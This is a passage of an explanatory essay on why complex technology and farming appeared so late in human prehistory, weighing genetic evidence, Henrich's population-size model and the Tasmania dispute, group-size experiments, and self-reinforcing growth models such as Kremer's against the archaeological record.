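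Ilan Libedinsky and colleagues tried to look further back by estimating when genetic variants associated with human traits first arose. They combined a catalog of these variants with a separate set of age estimates, and found that the ages peaked at about 55,000 years and 1.1 million years. Variants associated with the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, tended to be young. Some readers took this as evidence of a recent burst of brain evolution, close to the date of the supposed revolution in behavior.

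Hawks, in *Did two pulses of evolution supercharge human cognition?*, pointed out that a recent peak is the default expectation. New variants arise in every generation and most soon disappear, so most of those in any population are young, whether or not they have any effect. Studies also tend to leave out the rarest variants, which are usually the youngest, and this turns a steadily falling curve into a peak. The variants associated with traits had a smaller recent peak than variants in general. Hawks attributed the difference to the studies' difficulty in detecting the effects of rare variants and to natural selection, which removes many harmful variants before they grow old.

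The neocortex result was a small difference based on only 130 variants. A more basic limitation is that studies of this kind look for variants that some people have and others lack, so they can't detect a change that everyone now shares, such as a mutation that might have given all living people language.

Hawks's objection is convincing, and notable because it comes from a leading advocate of recent human evolution. It removes the genetic support for a pulse 55,000 years ago but does not affect the ancient DNA evidence.

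Even so, the changes found in ancient DNA can't explain why farming began so late. They happened over the past 10,000 years, after people in western Asia had started to farm, and the evidence for them comes only from Europe. Children from recent hunter-gatherer societies also learn to farm and read without inheriting European genes. Farming and town life could well have altered human biology afterward. To find out whether minds were also changing before farming, researchers would need to trace the same variants back 50,000 years and on other continents. Song and colleagues think ancient DNA now makes this possible.

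## Population size and contact between groups

If people 135,000 years ago had much the same abilities as people today, one possible limit on what they did with those abilities was the number of people they could learn from. When a small band's best toolmaker dies, there may be nobody left who knows the craft well. Large groups, and small groups that often meet, have more people to invent techniques and remember them. On this view, early *Homo sapiens* were spread too thinly across Africa to build up difficult skills or keep them.

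### Henrich's model

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), turned this idea into a mathematical model. It describes *N* people learning a skill, such as making a barbed spear, and gives each of them a score, *z*, for how good they are at it. Each generation goes through the same steps:

1. Every learner tries to copy the most skilled person.
2. Most learners do worse than that person. The most common result falls short by an amount α (alpha), which is large for skills that are hard to learn.
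3. Results vary, and β (beta) measures how widely. Through luck or a useful mistake, a few learners end up better than the person they copied.
4. The learners grow up, and the next generation copies the best of them.

Henrich assumed that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of high values. In such a distribution, the best of *N* people is on average β ln *N* above the group's mean. If copying were perfect, the mean would therefore rise by β ln *N* in each generation. Copying errors pull it back down. The long tail puts the average copy 0.577β above the most common one, so the average loss is α − 0.577β. The change in mean skill per generation is the gain minus the loss:

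Δz̄ = β ln *N* − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill improves if this number is positive and declines if it is negative. Setting it to zero gives the critical population, *N*\*, below which people gradually lose the skill:

*N*\* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

The table works this out for three levels of difficulty. It gives the change in skill as a multiple of β.

| α/β | Critical population | Change per generation, 4,000 learners | Change per generation, 1,000 learners |
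|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | About 620 | +1.9 | +0.5 |
| 8 | About 1,670 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| 9 | About 4,550 | −0.1 | −1.5 |

A modest increase in difficulty requires a much larger population, since raising α/β by one multiplies *N*\* by about 2.7. Adding people has diminishing returns, because doubling the number of learners adds the same 0.69β whether the group grows from 100 to 200 or from 10,000 to 20,000.

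*N* is the number of people who share what they know, so it can be much larger than the size of one band if bands often meet. In the model, everyone has the same mental abilities, so two populations with identical brains could leave very different archaeological remains. Henrich suggested that this might account for some of the differences between Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*.

### The dispute over Tasmania

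Henrich built the model to explain the history of Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, when the sea was lower. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising water flooded the land bridge and isolated their descendants. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, nets and sewn bark canoes.

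Excavations suggest that Tasmanians had once made more kinds of tools. At Rocky Cape, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by 3 to 1 about 7,000 years ago and by 15 to 1 about 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago there were no bone tools at all. Fish had supplied about a fifth of the islanders' meat, but fish bones disappear from sites all over Tasmania by 3,800 years ago. Stone tools improved slightly. Henrich argued that isolation had reduced the number of learners, so people lost the hardest skills and kept the easy ones.

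About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans came. Henrich estimated *N* at about 1,000 by leaving out children and assuming that men and women learned different skills. To illustrate the effect, he said that a fall from 4,000 learners to 1,000 would turn slow improvement into loss for a skill with an α/β of 9. But under his equation, 4,000 learners would already be slowly losing that skill. This error doesn't undermine his argument, because a skill with a ratio of 8 behaves as he described. However, nobody has measured the ratio for any Tasmanian tool.

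Other archaeologists thought the Tasmanians had sensibly given up fish because seals and seabirds were a better source of food. Henrich replied that people in similar places chose differently. Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, is farther south and has a similar maritime climate. Its people also hunted seals and birds, but they fished with nets and barbed spears too, and made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north. The 5,500 Tiwi lived on two islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland. Their food-getting tools were about as simple as the Tasmanians'.

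Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, deny that Tasmanians lost complex skills. Bone points are the only artifacts that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and the other missing tools may never have existed there. Bone points were also easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Later Tasmanians wove baskets, built seaworthy bark canoes and mined ochre, all of which are harder. Henrich's model predicts that people lose the hardest skills first, so it does not explain why Tasmanians would lose an easy one and keep harder ones. Read (2012), in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, also found that the Tasmanian data did not support the model.

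In their reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), Henrich, Boyd and colleagues deferred discussion of Tasmania to a separate paper and said that little depended on it. They did point out that a simple object can be part of a more complicated technology. A bow is useless to people who have forgotten how to make bowstrings, and Tasmanians may have used some of their bone tools to make warm clothing. This is reasonable, but no such clothing has survived. The fish bones are also disputed because one archaeologist thinks they came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich noted that this would not explain why seal bones continue in later layers when fish bones do not. Tasmanians certainly gave up bone points and probably gave up fishing, but that is much less than the broad loss of technology the model was meant to explain.

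### Many small groups

*Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior* (Powell, Shennan and Thomas, 2009) simulated many small groups scattered across a landscape, because Ice Age people did not live in one large pool of learners. Simulated children first learned from a parent and could then learn from another adult, with a preference for skilled ones. Some people moved to other groups, usually nearby. Everyone began with a skill of 10. The researchers ran each simulation 100 times and checked whether average skill had risen after 100 generations.

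Once there were about 50 groups, skill depended on how close together the groups were and how much people moved between them, and adding more groups made little difference. In one test, the researchers packed groups ten times as densely into one half of the landscape as into the other. Skill stayed higher in the crowded half, even though people could cross the boundary. When the two halves were equally crowded but people in one half traveled ten times as far, skill stayed higher in that half. Migration had much the same effect as making each group larger, and it helped most with the hardest skills.

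Powell and his co-authors then used estimates of past population size from mitochondrial DNA to look for a real population density at which modern behavior appeared. These estimates give the effective population, which is the size of an idealized, evenly mixing population with the same genetic diversity. It is usually well below the number of people alive. For Europe 45,000 years ago, when they date the start of the Upper Paleolithic, the estimate was about 2,900, or one person per 3,000 square kilometers. Sub-Saharan Africa reached the same density about 101,000 years ago, close to the time of its early ornaments and engravings.

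The match is less impressive than it sounds. The 95% range for the European figure is about 280 to 15,900, so the critical density could be far higher or lower. In southern Asia, the method predicts modern behavior about 52,000 years ago, but the earliest evidence Powell and colleagues knew of was from about 30,000 years ago. In northern and central Asia, the predicted date is about 40,000 years ago, but the first site with the full Upper Paleolithic pattern is from about 22,000 years ago. They suggested that the Asian populations were too divided for the genetic method to work, or that groups there had too little contact. For the Middle East and North Africa, the method gives a date of about 40,000 years ago, which seemed to fit the evidence in 2009, but the beads from Skhul and several Moroccan caves are at least twice that old.

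The genetic estimates also showed no fall in African population between 70,000 and 40,000 years ago, when many of the early innovations were missing. Powell and colleagues replied that their method could have missed short crashes, perhaps during dry periods. If it can miss such crashes, it provides only weak support for the match at 101,000 years ago.

Newer estimates from many parts of the genome do not support the theory. According to Vaesen and colleagues, they show Africa's population shrinking between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, while modern traits were appearing there, and Europe's population at its lowest when the Upper Paleolithic began. Henrich and colleagues answered that genetic methods do not separate the size of a population from how divided it was. Isolated groups preserve different genetic variants, so a divided population can look large, but isolation also prevents skills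 from spreading, as a small population would. This is a good reason to distrust both the newer and the older estimates as tests of the theory. The problem is especially serious for Africa if early *Homo sapiens* lived there in several partly separate populations, as many researchers now think.

Shell beads are another difficulty for Henrich's and Powell's models of skill loss. Choosing shells that already have holes and stringing them is easy to learn, so even a small group should have remembered how to do it. Population could still matter through contact between groups, without any loss of skill. People who often meet strangers have more reason to wear something that shows who they are, and may stop wearing it when strangers stop coming.

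### Whom people copy

Population size matters in these models only because learners can find and copy someone better than average. Vaesen and colleagues argue that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents. If everyone copies a parent, and copies are as good as the originals on average, a larger population brings no gain. In earlier simulations, Vaesen also found no link with population size when learners copied whatever most people did. When learners copied someone at random, the link appeared only within a certain range of population sizes.

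In 2004, Henrich had already considered learning from parents. If learners copy the best person a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the equation for the change in skill is multiplied by *p*. Skill changes more slowly, but the critical population stays the same unless *p* is zero. If *p* is 0.1, gains and losses take ten times as long, which hardly matters over 100,000 years.

The evidence from living people suggests that *p* is above zero. Aka foragers in central Africa told researchers that they had learned most skills from a parent, but in the same study, boys and young men learned to hunt elephants from great hunters and to heal from respected shamans. Henrich and colleagues describe a similar pattern in Fiji, where people learn first from their families and later from others, especially in activities where some people are much better than the rest. They seem to be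 right about this, but Vaesen and colleagues have a stronger objection to the further step from skill to technology. A smaller group that catches fewer fish with its nets could practice more, trade for fish, or accept a smaller catch because it has fewer people to feed, instead of switching to something simpler.

### Comparing toolkits

Islands are good places to test the theory because the sea limits contact, so it is easier to tell who learned from whom. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the tools that ten Pacific island societies used to get food from the sea around the time of early European contact. Larger populations tended to have more kinds of tool, and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. But the relationship was far from exact. Yap had 43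 kinds for about 4,800 people, while the Trobriand Islands had only 19 for about 8,000.

*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar pattern in 40 small farming and herding societies. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in how many kinds of food-getting tool a society had, and 39% of the variation in how complex its tools were. Both relationships held when the researchers controlled for environmental risk, the chance that a food supply will fail.

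Studies of foragers give a different result. Collard's team counted the tools, and the parts of each tool, used by hunter-gatherers in North America in the early period of European contact. The journal introduction *Tool use as adaptation* reports that the results best supported the idea that people in riskier environments make more specialized and elaborate tools. A complicated harpoon is worth the trouble, for example, where missing one seal could mean going hungry. Planer and Pain report that several other surveys of foragers also found that risk predicted tool complexity better than population density did.

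Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one other factor. Only two, one of Pacific islanders and one of farmers and herders, found an effect of population size. Even those results might reflect specialization, which neither study controlled for. Larger societies can support full-time blacksmiths or carpenters, who have more time to practice.

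Henrich and colleagues objected that three of the six negative studies used the same or very similar data and that another contained no statistical test. Their main complaint was that the forager studies used counts for small local groups, while the theory concerns everyone who shares knowledge. Several of these groups in California belonged to trading networks with a common shell currency, and nine of the groups studied were neighboring groups of Shoshone. They argued that comparing such groups is like trying to explain the tools in American cities by the size of each city.

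The population counts were also doubtful. Henrich and colleagues compared the negative studies' figures for 15 Californian groups with those in an earlier review that had kept only well-supported estimates, and just one matched. The North Foothills Yokuts numbered 360 in the studies and 3,900 in the review. Errors that large would hide any real relationship.

These criticisms make the negative results much less informative, but they don't turn them into evidence for the theory. They also risk making the theory untestable, because its defenders can explain away any failure by saying that the real pool of learners was larger than the census. A fair test needs a measure of contact that researchers choose before they look at the tools. The Pacific study comes closest, but it covers only ten societies, too few to separate the effect of population from everything else that differs between a small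 atoll and Hawaii.

Henrich and colleagues also point to language, which people learn entirely from one another and depends less on the environment than tools do. In Polynesia, larger populations have gained new words faster and lost old ones more slowly. This supports a general link between population size and culture, though remembering a word is much easier than learning to build a canoe.

### Experiments on group size

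In a laboratory, researchers can set the size of a group and control who sees whose work. Maxime Derex and colleagues did this in 2013 with a computer game for groups of two, four, eight or 16 people. Players first saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, which earned more if made well. The larger groups kept their knowledge better and improved on it more often. Small groups were much more likely to lose the ability to make the net and fall back on the arrowhead. Other teams have found that larger groups also do better at tasks such as tying knots and solving jigsaw puzzles.

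A 2010 experiment with paper planes found no effect of group size, which Henrich and colleagues attributed to the task being too easy. In a later experiment, reported in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, the planes flew farther over successive generations when each learner saw one earlier plane, but not when learners saw two or four. The larger groups did produce better planes to copy, but the researchers suspect that seeing several designs overloaded people's memories, so they copied the good ones less accurately. Having more people to learn from may therefore help only when learners can tell whose work is best and have time to study it.

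Bell applied the model to a real craft in a field study in Tonga. Women there were learning a difficult weaving technique that Tongans had lost after European contact and were reconstructing from an old museum piece. According to Henrich and colleagues, Bell found that the learners' skills followed a Gumbel distribution. He also estimated the model's α and β, and concluded that people could plausibly lose the skill again if their teachers weren't good enough.

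More contact is not always better. In 2016, Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd asked groups to develop a virtual medicine by combining ingredients. In some groups, everyone could see everyone else's results. Other groups of the same size were divided into smaller teams with limited contact. The fully connected groups soon copied the same successful recipe and stopped exploring. The divided groups followed different paths, and when their teams later shared what they had found, some combined their recipes into better ones that no fully connected group discovered.

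*Greater than the sum of its parts?* describes a mathematical model with a similar result, in which separate populations invent different things and migrants bring these inventions together. Small changes in population size had disproportionately large effects on the number of inventions. When migration was rare, some of the gains were temporary, which is reminiscent of the African industries that appeared and vanished.

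All these experiments are short, and in most of them players can see from a score who is doing best. The experiments show that group size and contact can affect what people keep and improve, but not how large the effect was in a population whose members met a few times a year and had a whole childhood to learn.

### Contact between African groups

Archaeologists can sometimes trace contact directly. In a study published at the end of 2021, Jennifer Miller and Yiming Wang measured more than 1,500 ostrich eggshell beads from 31 sites in southern and eastern Africa. From about 50,000 to 33,000 years ago, people in the two regions made nearly identical beads, although they lived thousands of kilometers apart. After that the styles diverged. Miller and Wang inferred that a long chain of contacts had linked the regions and then broken, perhaps because heavy rain flooded the land between them. The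 period of similar beads overlaps with the beginning of the Later Stone Age, as one would expect from the theory. However, the similarity could also come from a tradition that both groups had inherited.

In 2024 Cecilia Padilla-Iglesias and colleagues looked for old connections among ten hunter-gatherer populations in central Africa by comparing their musical instruments, foraging tools, specialized words and genomes. Musical instruments were widely shared, and their distribution matched that of the oldest DNA segments the groups share, which date from before farming reached the region. Many words for music seem to be older than the Bantu languages these people now speak. So long-distance contact in central Africa probably began long ago.

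Foraging tools, however, had spread less than musical instruments and seemed to depend more on the local environment. People who know about a neighbor's net or trap may have no use for it in a different forest. This fits the finding that risk predicts foragers' toolkits better than population does. It also suggests that contact could have mattered more for ornaments and music than for hunting gear.

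Genetic evidence from the far south points toward isolation. In 2025 Mattias Jakobsson and colleagues published the genomes of 28 people who had lived in southern Africa between about 10,200 and 150 years ago. All those who lived more than 1,400 years ago fell outside the range of genetic variation among living people, including today's San. That suggests few outsiders had settled there for a very long time. Ideas can travel without many people resettling, so this doesn't contradict the bead evidence. But archaeologists have also found some of the earliest engravings and paint in southern Africa. If its people were isolated that early too, they did not need frequent contact with the rest of the continent to innovate.

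### Cause or effect

Even a strong link between population and technology would not show that population came first. Better weapons and warmer clothes keep more people alive, and a new way of getting food can support a larger group on the same land. Powell and colleagues expected such feedback but left it out of their simulation. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* criticizes models of culture for usually holding population constant, since innovations such as farming and medicine change population size. Fogarty and colleagues (2017) note that theorists tend to stress population while statistical studies often point to the environment, and argue for modeling how such causes interact.

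The best evidence that population size can affect technology comes from cases where something else determined the population's size. Experimenters choose the size of each group, so a group's success can't have made it larger. On Pacific islands, the amount of land limits the population, though a large island may also offer more kinds of fishing. Tasmania would be an excellent natural experiment because the sea isolated people regardless of their tools, but disagreement over what they lost makes it hard to use.

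Henrich's theory predicts that population or contact increases before technology advances, so the main evidence for Ice Age Africa is the order of events. Richard Klein and Teresa Steele tested this in 2013 with shellfish from South African sites. When more people gather shellfish, fewer of the animals live long enough to grow large, so small shells suggest a large human population. Shells from the Middle Stone Age were consistently larger than those from the Later Stone Age, even when both had formed in similar conditions. Klein and Steele concluded that population stayed low while the early beads and engravings were being made, and rose sharply only around the change to the Later Stone Age.

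This is good evidence against the idea that a growing population produced the first symbolic objects, at least on that coast. Better contact between small groups could still have produced them, since shell size doesn't indicate how often people met. In the Later Stone Age, population and technology changed at about the same time and may well have driven each other, but the dates are too imprecise to show which changed first.

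If they did, it is harder to explain why the process took so long. A population that grows by only 0.1% a year doubles about every 700 years, or more than 140 times in 100,000 years. No foraging population could have kept that up, so hunger, disease or a changing climate must have repeatedly stopped growth. Low numbers may have been the main limit on difficult skills, but then whatever kept the numbers low was the deeper cause of the delay.

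## Whether slow accumulation alone explains the lag

Early populations may have stayed small and their tools simple without any special cause. If people make new techniques largely out of old ones, a group with few techniques invents slowly. Each invention then makes more inventions possible, so growth speeds up, but it looks flat for most of its course even though its cause never changes. If human technology grew this way, we don't need a mutation or other late trigger to explain the long wait for farming.

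### Growth that feeds on itself

Suppose people invent mainly by combining two things they already have. Ten techniques make 45 possible pairs and 100 techniques make 4,950, so a tenfold increase in techniques gives people about a hundred times as many chances to invent. If a fixed share of the pairs turns out to be useful, the number of techniques, *T*, grows at a rate proportional to its own square:

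d*T*/d*t* = *kT*²

The solution is *T* = *T*₀ / (1 − *t*/*S*), where *T*₀ is the starting number and *S* is the time at which *T* would become infinite. In the table, *T*₀ is 1 and *S* is 200,000 years.

| Year | *T* | Years until *T* doubles again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 50,000 |
| 150,000 | 4 | 25,000 |
| 175,000 | 8 | 12,500 |
| 187,500 | 16 | 6,250 |
| 193,750 | 32 | 3,125 |

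Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. *k* and everyone's capacity to invent stay the same throughout, but somebody looking back from the end would see a long stagnation followed by a revolution, and might look for the revolution's cause. The example assumes the 200,000 years, so it doesn't predict when the revolution comes. Nothing real can become infinite, so some other process has to slow the growth before the end.

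Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) make the boldest claim of this kind in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*. In their model, people modify single goods or combine up to four of them, with a small fixed chance of success each time. They think this process has been the same for at least 200,000 years and was certain to produce a takeoff eventually. They call their theory deflationary because it needs no special cause, and they think the time and place of the Industrial Revolution were largely accidental.

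However, the model was fitted to world output since AD 1, only the last 1% of the period it describes. The fits also assume that the whole world had 50 or 88 distinct goods in AD 1, which seems too few, since Hawaiians alone later had 71 kinds of tool for getting food from the sea. The model shows that an unchanging process can produce a late takeoff, but these fits barely test whether such a process produced the real one.

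### More people and more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer arrived at the same curve by counting people instead of techniques. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, made three assumptions:

1. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, and everyone can use the result. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast.
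2. Better technology produces more food from the same land.
3. Population grows until food per person falls back to a bare minimum.

Together these give a population growth rate of *gp*/(1 − α), where *p* is the population, *g* is how inventive each person is, and α measures how much output rises when more people work the same land. Since the growth rate is proportional to *p*, the number of people added each year is proportional to *p*², as in the example above. Unlike Henrich's model, this one has no critical population below which skills decline. Even a small population improves its technology, but very slowly.

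By Kremer's figures, world population grew by less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC. At that rate, it would take about 95,000 years to double. It grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1, and by 0.073% a year from AD 1 to 1600. Growth sped up as the population rose, and Kremer found the same relationship in three other sets of population estimates. The relationship no longer held in the later 20th century, when people in richer countries began having fewer children.

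Kremer's model would explain why Ice Age populations stayed low. Technology limited them, and technology improved slowly because there were so few people to improve it. The model's weakest assumption for this period is that everyone can use every idea. A good trap invented in the Kalahari would not have helped people in Morocco unless they heard about it. Kremer allows ideas to take a very long time to spread, but if the inventors forgot an idea before passing it on, it would never have added to the technology available to others.

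### Inventions that change the pace of invention

Both models produce a smooth curve, whereas archaeologists often describe long periods of little change broken by bursts. Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2016), in *Game-Changing Innovations*, tried to produce bursts without any outside cause. Their simulated people occasionally make a large invention, or "lucky leap". Each leap makes several smaller inventions worthwhile, as the bow might do for different kinds of arrowhead. People also lose tools at random, and small populations lose them more often. If they lose a large invention, they also lose the smaller ones that depend on it.

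With a constant population and a constant rate of loss, the number of tools rises until gains and losses balance, then levels off. In one simulation of 20 people, it settled at around 480 tools but still fluctuated, with a small burst whenever a leap brought related tools with it. This level is proportional to the square of the population, so doubling the number of people quadruples it.

A few leaps also change the conditions for later invention. Some increase the food supply, and the simulations were set so that each of these multiplied the population by 1.2 to 1.6. A larger population invents more tools and forgets fewer. Other leaps, such as writing, reduce losses directly. After either kind, the number of tools climbs quickly to a new level. The simulations reproduced the general pattern of the archaeological record, with rare large bursts, frequent small ones, and occasional collapses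 when people lost an invention that had been preserving the others.

Chance made a great difference between two runs with identical settings. One had long flat stretches between sudden rises, while the other climbed fairly steadily because its important inventions happened to come closer together. On this view, the length of the lag might be partly luck.

Kolodny and colleagues did not try to match the simulation to real dates, and they warn that gaps in the record can make gradual change look sudden. Their model is also compatible with the explanations it is meant to replace. They note that Klein's mutation would appear in it as a higher chance of lucky leaps, and they expect that environmental and genetic changes played a part in history. Their result is a good reason not to infer a change in the brain from a burst of new tools, but it doesn't show that any particular burst lacked an outside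 cause.

### Counting lives instead of years

If ideas come from people, the lag is better measured in total years of human life than in calendar years. In Kremer's model, technology improves by the same proportion for every billion years of human life, whether a small population lives those years over an ice age or billions of people live them in a few months.

The best-known count of human lives is *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, from the Population Reference Bureau (PRB), an American research organization. The 2022 version estimates that about 117 billion people have been born, 9 billion (7.7%) of them before 8000 BCE, around when farming began. By PRB's dating, the period before 8000 BCE covers 95% of our species' existence. On the same assumptions, the next 9 billion births took only about 5,000 years, until roughly 3000 BCE, when people in Mesopotamia were already writing.

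The Population Reference Bureau's estimate starts with two people in 190,000 BCE, which the bureau acknowledges is a simplification. The population reaches 2 million by 50,000 BCE and 5 million by 8000 BCE, with constant growth between those dates and 80 births a year for every 1,000 people. The bureau chose that very high birth rate because it assumes a life expectancy of about 10 years.

The starting date greatly affects the estimate. PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* (2018) began with two people in 50,000 BCE and counted only 1.1 billion births before 8000 BCE, about 1% of its total of 108 billion. The newer table seems to have kept this figure by mistake. It still gives 1.1 billion births between 50,000 and 8000 BCE, although that period now begins with 2 million people. At the stated birth rate, growth from 2 million to 5 million people would produce about 11 billion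 births. The table also gives 7.9 billion births for the period before 50,000 BCE, but the stated method gives 1.6 billion. With both figures corrected, about 12.6 billion people were born before 8000 BCE, or 10% of the total.

The birth rate is also doubtful. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026), an article on a personal website, points out that no well-documented population has had a life expectancy as low as 10 years for long. It assumes about 30 years for foragers and estimates 2.9 billion births before 10,000 BC out of 66 billion in all, or a little over 4%. Its Ice Age population figures are very rough because most are guesses by an AI model. By contrast, Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* calls the 117 billion total far too small.

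All the estimates that start near 200,000 years ago put a tenth or less of all births before farming, so the lag is much less remarkable in lives than in years. A few billion lives is still a lot, but they were scattered over several continents, and perhaps half of the children died before they were five, so far fewer adults could learn from one another at any time than the totals suggest.

### Stone tools over three million years

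Stone tools are the only technology with a record long enough to show whether accumulation was under way. *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began* (Paige and Perreault, 2024) measured complexity by the number of separate steps needed to make a tool, such as striking with a hard hammer or turning the core. The sample was 62 tool-making sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology traced back more than half a million*.

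To estimate how complicated a tool can become when nobody builds on earlier generations' knowledge, researchers looked at chimpanzee tools, stones flaked by beginners, and experiments in which flakes were struck at random. These took between one and six steps. *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (ASU News, 2024) reports that ancient tools stayed within this range until about 1.8 million years ago. From then until 600,000 years ago they took four to seven steps, and afterward five to 18.

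If that is right, people were building on inherited knowledge long before *Homo sapiens* existed. This helps the case for slow accumulation, since our species would have joined a process already running. *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (Paige 2022), the dissertation behind the study, also found hardly any difference between Neanderthals, with a median of 10.5 steps, and Ice Age *Homo sapiens*, with a median of 10. But those medians come from only six Neanderthal sequences and 11 *Homo sapiens* sequences.

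The pace of change fits the theory less well. In the dissertation, the median sequence had five steps before about 770,000 years ago, 10 from then until the end of the Pleistocene, and 11.5 in the Holocene. The median doubled early and then rose very little, whereas self-reinforcing growth should have been fastest at the end. The longest sequences did keep getting longer, from seven steps to 15 and then 19. There may also be a limit to how many steps are worth taking to shape a stone, so people could have gone on inventing in other materials. The psychologist Alex Mesoudi similarly said in Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* that ropes, nets and wooden structures might have been accumulating even earlier without leaving a trace.

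The date of 600,000 years is also uncertain. Paige had earlier concluded that people relied on cumulative culture by about 2 million years ago. He had only 12 sequences from before 770,000 years ago and 44 from after, so rare complicated tools were more likely to turn up in the later period. When he used fewer of the recent sites to compensate, a speed-up within the past million years was still the most likely result, but nearly all other dates became possible too.

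### Losses and plateaus

The African record contains many innovations that people later gave up, and such losses are a serious problem for a theory that depends on very slow growth. In the worked example, technology at first grows by one part in 200,000 a year. If people also lost one technique in 100,000 each year, *T* would shrink from the beginning and there would be no takeoff. For growth to stay slightly positive for 100,000 years, gains would have to exceed losses by a tiny margin throughout.

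Kremer accepts that adding losses to his model could leave a small population stuck or even drive it to extinction, but he thinks this matters only in a few cases, such as small islands. The record of early toolmaking gives him some support. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, looked for gaps between dated African sites of the Oldowan, an early stone tool industry, and found none long enough to suggest that toolmaking had died out. People did later lose particular tools and ornaments, but a loss in one region was not necessarily a loss to the whole species. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) presents a model that includes both gains and losses and can still produce a long, slow advance and a sudden upturn.

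Old techniques can also stop contributing to new ones without anyone forgetting them. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, modeled inventions that become less useful in making new ones as they age. If inventions aged slowly enough, their number could still grow explosively. If their usefulness fell exponentially, growth sped up at first but then became linear.

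A flat stretch in the record could be the early part of a rising curve or a true plateau, where gains and losses cancel out. Time alone would end the slow early part of a curve, but a plateau lasts until something shifts the balance, such as a lucky invention, as Kolodny and colleagues propose, or a change in the environment. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* emphasizes how little technology advanced over tens of thousands of years, even counting only from 40,000 years ago. That fits a plateau better, though archaeologists see too little of what people made to be sure.

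### What happened in isolated regions

When the ice sheets melted, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the rest of the world and from one another. Kremer treated this as a natural experiment. His model predicts that larger regions, which started with more people, advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World was the most technologically advanced, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by land area. The odds of the two orders matching by chance are 1 in 24. The population of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it, and adding the island as a fifth region lowers the odds to 1 in 120.

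The ranking is as expected if people with equal abilities were at different points on the same curve. But four or five regions is a very small sample, and large landmasses also have more plant and animal species that people might domesticate. The population densities fit less well. When set to match the Old World's density in 1500, the model gives the Americas about 0.056 people per square kilometer, less than a sixth of Kremer's own estimate of 0.36. People in several separate regions also began farming within a few thousand years of one another. That is hard to explain if each region had to reach farming through its own slow accumulation, and even harder if the timing depended on luck.

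### A curve that fits too much

Models of self-reinforcing growth can be made to fit many different histories. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) applies one combinatorial model to biological evolution, world population, economic output and American patents. Solé and colleagues needed three different growth laws for different stretches of the patent record alone. If the same equation can describe the history of both life and patents, a good fit to human prehistory is weak evidence about what caused the pattern.

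Other curves can also look flat and then shoot upward. The discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity* mentions one alternative, a sum of exponentials, in which several activities each grow at their own steady rate and the fastest eventually dominates. Foraging, farming and industry might be such activities, in which case special causes would again be needed to explain how each one started. There is also little independent evidence that culture in general grows ever faster. According to *Complexity and technological evolution*, one study cited as evidence for this counted outstanding contributions to academic fields, which naturally multiplied after the scientific revolution.

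The curve has also failed as a forecast. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues calculated, partly in jest, that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Random Lives puts the 2026 population at about 8.3 billion. This failure doesn't count against the theory's account of prehistory, because the population growth rate had been falling for decades for reasons that did not apply in the Ice Age.

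The curve fits less well over the period that matters for the lag. If it reaches infinity in 2026, it implies about six times as many people in AD 1 as in 10,000 BC, but Kremer's table shows a more than 40-fold rise, from 4 million to 170 million. Working back from 170 million, the curve gives a world population of 29 million in 10,000 BC, while the published estimates that Random Lives collected range from 1 million to 20 million. Between 300,000 and 10,000 BC, the curve instead overstates growth, rising 25-fold compared with fourfold in Kremer's figures.

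Estimates of these early populations are largely guesswork, but they would have to be badly wrong to fit a model in which growth feeds on itself. Such growth could produce a long lag without any change in people's minds. But it does not easily explain why the population grew so slowly during the Ice Age and so quickly afterward, which suggests that something else changed near the start of the Holocene.

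## Climate, farming and settled life

People in western Asia took up farming soon after the Holocene brought warmer, wetter and steadier weather, so the change in climate may explain why farming began only then. Some researchers also attribute the beads, engravings and new weapons of the African Middle Stone Age to climate, but that claim needs to be tested separately.

### Wet phases in South Africa

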